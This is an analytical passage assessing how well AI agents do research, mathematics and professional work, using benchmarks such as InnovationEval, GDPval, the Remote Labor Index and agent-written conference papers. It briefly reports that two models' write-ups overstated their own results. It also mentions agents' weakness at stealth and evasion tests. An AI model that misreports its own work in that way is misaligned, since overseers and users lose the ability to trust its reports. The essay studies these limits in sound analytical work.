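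These figures allow a rough estimate of a time horizon. If the typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a logistic curve through both points gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to the estimates for security and software since 2024. But two points are too few to test whether the curve fits, and the October figures describe the whole system, including any improvements to the scaffold.

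The mix of tasks may also have changed. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If researchers gave agents only these two kinds of task, and the share of monitoring tasks rose from 10% to 50%, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 52% even if the agents had not improved. Such a shift is plausible because OpenAI's previous report, from September, found a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring.

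The bias could also understate the agents' improvement, because researchers were delegating more long and high-level tasks, according to the September report. OpenAI cautions that the rise does not measure a change in capability alone.

The difficulty and outcome of these tasks are less certain than in a CTF. In September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, estimated how long a person would have needed, and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. It changed its method for the November comparison. According to the September report, researchers had also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

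OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of over sixty research tasks in six categories, which range from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the output, so OpenAI's success rates are mostly for work that a person had already chosen and defined.

### Inventing a training method

In InnovationEval, Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent something as good as a published training technique they had not seen. The first version used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its previous mistakes.

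*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, the two models would have raised it to 51.5 and 50.2. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

The comparison sets a high bar, because most ideas that researchers try do not work and Epoch AI chose one that did. A typical researcher with the same budget might also have achieved only a small part of the gain. The result shows that these models could not reliably produce a good new method, but it does not show that they were worse at this than most people in the field. It is also based on a single technique.

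A test like this also soon stops measuring invention, because newer models learn about the technique. Two newer models already knew about it, so their better scores don't show that they are better at inventing. They still did not fully solve the task, which suggests that turning a known idea into a working method was hard too.

### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on whole research projects. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas of language models and one about detecting when a model's input data has changed. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model usage and a separate budget for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

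They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised most of the twelve collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand. Of the eleven who answered the question about this, nine had expected the agent to get stuck on errors it could not fix.

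The agents failed at deciding what to do. They began with reasonable hypotheses, similar to those of the original authors, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats to their claims instead of trying a different design.

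The agents had six days, while the original researchers had worked on their questions for months. Even so, more time would probably have helped the agents only if they had used it differently. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent and had abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours.

The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. This bias is unlikely to explain such low scores, especially since the agents' own AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms. Blind review can also be unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, so a developer who submitted enough weak papers could expect some acceptances.

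The scaffold does not seem to be the main cause of the failures. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and saw nearly all the same problems. But both models are now several months old, and two projects are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed.

METR has more recent evidence. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's time-horizon tests in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On the longer tasks, however, some other abilities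 were still improving exponentially.

### How research can speed up without AI inventors

These failures might seem to contradict another METR finding, about the pace of research inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the acceleration.

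Both findings can be true. If AI speeds up a share *f* of a team's work by a factor of *s* and leaves the rest unchanged, the team's overall speedup is

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*).

This formula is Amdahl's law. If agents do half of the work ten times as fast, the team speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even if agents did that half instantly, the team would only be twice as fast, because people would still need as long as before to choose the questions and interpret the results. Agents can therefore greatly accelerate research without having any good ideas, but further speedups must increasingly come from the work they do badly.

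The formula leaves out computing power, which also limits how many experiments a team can run. It treats people's share of the work as fixed, but researchers with fast agents may run experiments they would not have bothered with before. Those extra experiments may be less valuable than the ones they would have run anyway.

Outsiders cannot check METR's estimate in detail. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help Anthropic's competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

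### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics also rewards original ideas, but checking a finished proof requires much less judgement than checking a research paper. If someone has written the theorem and proof in the formal language of a proof assistant, the software can confirm that the proof is correct by verifying every logical step. Otherwise, specialists can check the proof by reading it.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong user djbinder, ranks open mathematics problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record was four in a year, so the recent pace was 16 times as high.

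Solving an open problem is a strong field test. No model can recall the answer from its training data unless an overlooked paper already contains it. The people who set the problem had no interest in making a model look good. And a model cannot pass with something that merely looks like a proof, as it might with a superficially convincing research paper or business report.

The results also suggest that AI can solve more than just neglected problems. The mathematician Terence Tao once described AI's contribution as exploring a "long tail" of problems and solving the easiest, but Djbinder's list contains the problems that mathematicians discuss most. Counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by searching through many cases, made up only a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results from the past decade.

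Experts still have to judge whether a correct proof is elegant. Jared Lichtman, who had spent four years proving a related conjecture, said that GPT-5.4 Pro's solution to a problem posed by Paul Erdős belonged in "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary collection of the most beautiful proofs.

Djbinder's count has some of the same limits as the count of software flaws. It does not show how much computing each solution took, how many attempts failed or how much mathematicians helped. More people have been using AI on famous problems, so the pace of solutions reflects a larger search as well as better models. But increased effort is a weaker explanation here than in security, because a larger search of software turns up more minor flaws, while these problems had stayed unsolved for years despite many mathematicians' attempts.

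A fixed list of problems is more useful for comparing models than a count of successes, because testing on it also shows failures. Epoch AI has built such a list, FrontierMath: Open Problems, from unsolved research problems. A tester can give each new model the same problems and the same budget. But a problem is no longer a reliable test once someone publishes a solution, so the list needs new problems as models improve.

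### Who found the enzymes?

A biological discovery is harder to check than a proof. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system did. A computer search can show that a group of genes looks unusual, but biologists need laboratory experiments to find out what those genes do.

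The dispute that followed was mostly about who deserved the credit. CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. He called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

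Anthropic's reply addressed a different possibility, that Claude had learned about the work from the Copenhagen team's conversations. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026) reports that the company said it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not read them. If true, this rules out the conversations as the source, but it does not answer Mestre's point about guidance, since a biologist who knows the field could steer a search towards a promising area without seeing anyone's unpublished results. Two groups can also make the same discovery independently.

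People can influence a search like this by choosing the databases, describing what a promising result would look like, and deciding which of the agents' findings to pursue. The last choice may matter most. If 950 agents each report a few candidates and an expert picks out the one that turns out to be important, the result depends on the expert's judgement as well as the agents' searching. Pass@k has a similar problem, because it counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, even if the model can't tell which one.

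Complete records would settle much of the dispute. Kirgis and colleagues documented every human intervention in their two projects. They fixed a fault in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day, and told the agents to make their papers more readable. Readers can see from this that the agents made the research decisions themselves. A comparable record of the enzyme search would contain the original instructions, every later message from a person, and the full list of candidates the agents returned.

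Even if the agents worked entirely alone, the discovery would be little evidence of how fast ability is rising, because nobody has reported what an older model would have found with the same databases, instructions and number of agents. The discovery also came from searching data, and skill at that may not extend to practical laboratory work, where novices with mid-2025 models did no better than those with only the internet.

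### Professional work, by comparison and by acceptance

OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, both test models on work that people are paid to do. In 2025, GPT-5 scored 38.8% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index.

GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and financial analysis. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work, and the tasks take about seven hours on average. The model usually has to produce a document, spreadsheet or presentation. An expert from the same occupation then compares it with a professional's version, without knowing which is which. A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score at least 50%.

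The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that freelancers completed for pay, in fields such as video production, architecture and product design. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard.

Part of the gap is due to the length of the work. Projects in the Remote Labor Index took freelancers about 29 hours on average, about as long as four GDPval tasks. If a project consisted of four such tasks and GPT-5 had to succeed at all of them, its success rate would be 0.388^4, or 2.3%, which is close to its actual score on the index.

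But this calculation is misleading, because a few very long projects raise the average. Half of the projects took 11.5 hours or less, the length of about 1.6 GDPval tasks. By the same reasoning, GPT-5 should have completed at least 21% of that half, or more than 10% of all the projects. Something other than length must have lowered its score substantially.

One likely cause is the kind of work, since models were much better at writing documents than at producing videos or three-dimensional designs, and they sometimes delivered damaged or incomplete files. Another is the success criterion. An architect's drawing with one room missing might still win some comparisons against a mediocre human drawing, but no client would accept it. Scores on a test that counts only acceptable projects can therefore stay near zero while models improve considerably, as happens with pass/fail tests of exploits.

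OpenAI's reported GDPval scores rose quickly, from 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. GPT-5.4 could not necessarily do 83% of these professionals' work, because GDPval provides a clear request and the relevant files, whereas a professional often has to find out what the client needs, track down missing information and revise the work after feedback. Experts also disagree about which of two pieces of work is better. In OpenAI's original study, two human graders agreed on only 71% of comparisons.

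Scores from 2025 on the Remote Labor Index can't show how well today's models would do. More recently, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its general index of capability. This is good evidence that a high benchmark score does not guarantee acceptable work. But one research organisation's tasks may not resemble those of a bank or a hospital, and the result does not show how much better the newest models were than the others.

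Law and finance also have a test of longer work. In January 2026, the recruiting company Mercor released APEX-Agents, a set of 480 tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. An agent has to find the information it needs in a project's files and use several applications. The best model at launch, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 24.0% of the tasks when given one attempt at each. As with the Remote Labor Index, launch scores are a poor guide to current ability.

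In medicine, OpenAI's HealthBench makes grading cheaper by having doctors write the criteria in advance and a language model check each answer against them. This works well for errors that a doctor can foresee, such as failing to recommend urgent care, but less well when an answer meets most of the criteria and still misses what matters most to the patient.

### Does progress follow ease of checking?

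The table orders some of these tests roughly from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Work | How testers recognise success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking AISI's Zero Energy network | The agent gains control of the target | 12 of 12 attempts (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Famous open problems in mathematics | A correct proof or counterexample | 32 of 100 resolved in six months |
| Inventing a training method | Measured gain after training | 15% of the human method's gain |
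| Professional documents (GDPval) | Blind comparison with a professional's version | 83.0% wins or ties (March 2026) |
| Freelance projects | A reasonable client would accept the work | 2.5% (October 2025) |
| AI research papers | Review by experts on the same question | 0 of 2 accepted |
| Designing AI evaluations | METR's staff find the design useful | None useful |

The strongest results are at the top of the table and the weakest mostly at the bottom. METR (2026) found a similar pattern at AI companies in its June progress report. Where progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement.

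Training is one likely reason. Reinforcement learning improves models by rewarding successful attempts, which is easiest when a program can recognise success. Epoch AI warned that the faster progress that came with reasoning models may not have extended to work that is harder to verify. Agents can also check easily verified work as they go, but an agent with a weak research question gets no signal that it has to try again.

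Two rows do not fit the pattern. Agents did badly at inventing a training method, even though a program can measure the gain from one. This may be because each attempt takes so much time and computation. A model can try many steps of a proof quickly, but it has to run a long, compute-heavy experiment to find out whether a training method works. If that is the reason, being able to check a result helps much less when the check is slow.

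GDPval is the other exception, since its scores more than doubled in about seven months even though experts have to grade the work. Its tasks are clearly defined, and models have had plenty of professional documents to learn from. The contrast with the rejected research papers suggests that how well a task is defined matters, as well as how easy the work is to check.

The weaker results all came from tests where the agent had to decide for itself what would count as a good result. The need for original thinking does not seem to explain the difference, since models solved many open problems in mathematics that needed new ideas. But the tests also differ in length, budget and the models tested, so it is unclear from them how much each factor matters.

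Better AI reviewers might narrow the gap. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' self-reviews never recommended accepting either of the two weak papers, which suggests that models could provide a useful training signal for research. However, the study included no good papers, so a reviewer that rejected every paper would have done equally well.

For now, faster agents can leave people with more checking to do. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight projects in which OpenAI and academic partners used agents to update scientific software. The agents could modernise old programs and speed them up, but much of the researchers' work shifted from writing code to verifying the results.

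In security research too, models have improved fastest at building exploits, where a program can confirm success, while maintainers still correct many of the severity ratings that models assign. METR also lists stealth and modelling an adversary among the agents' weaknesses, which fits the flat scores in Irregular's evasion tests.
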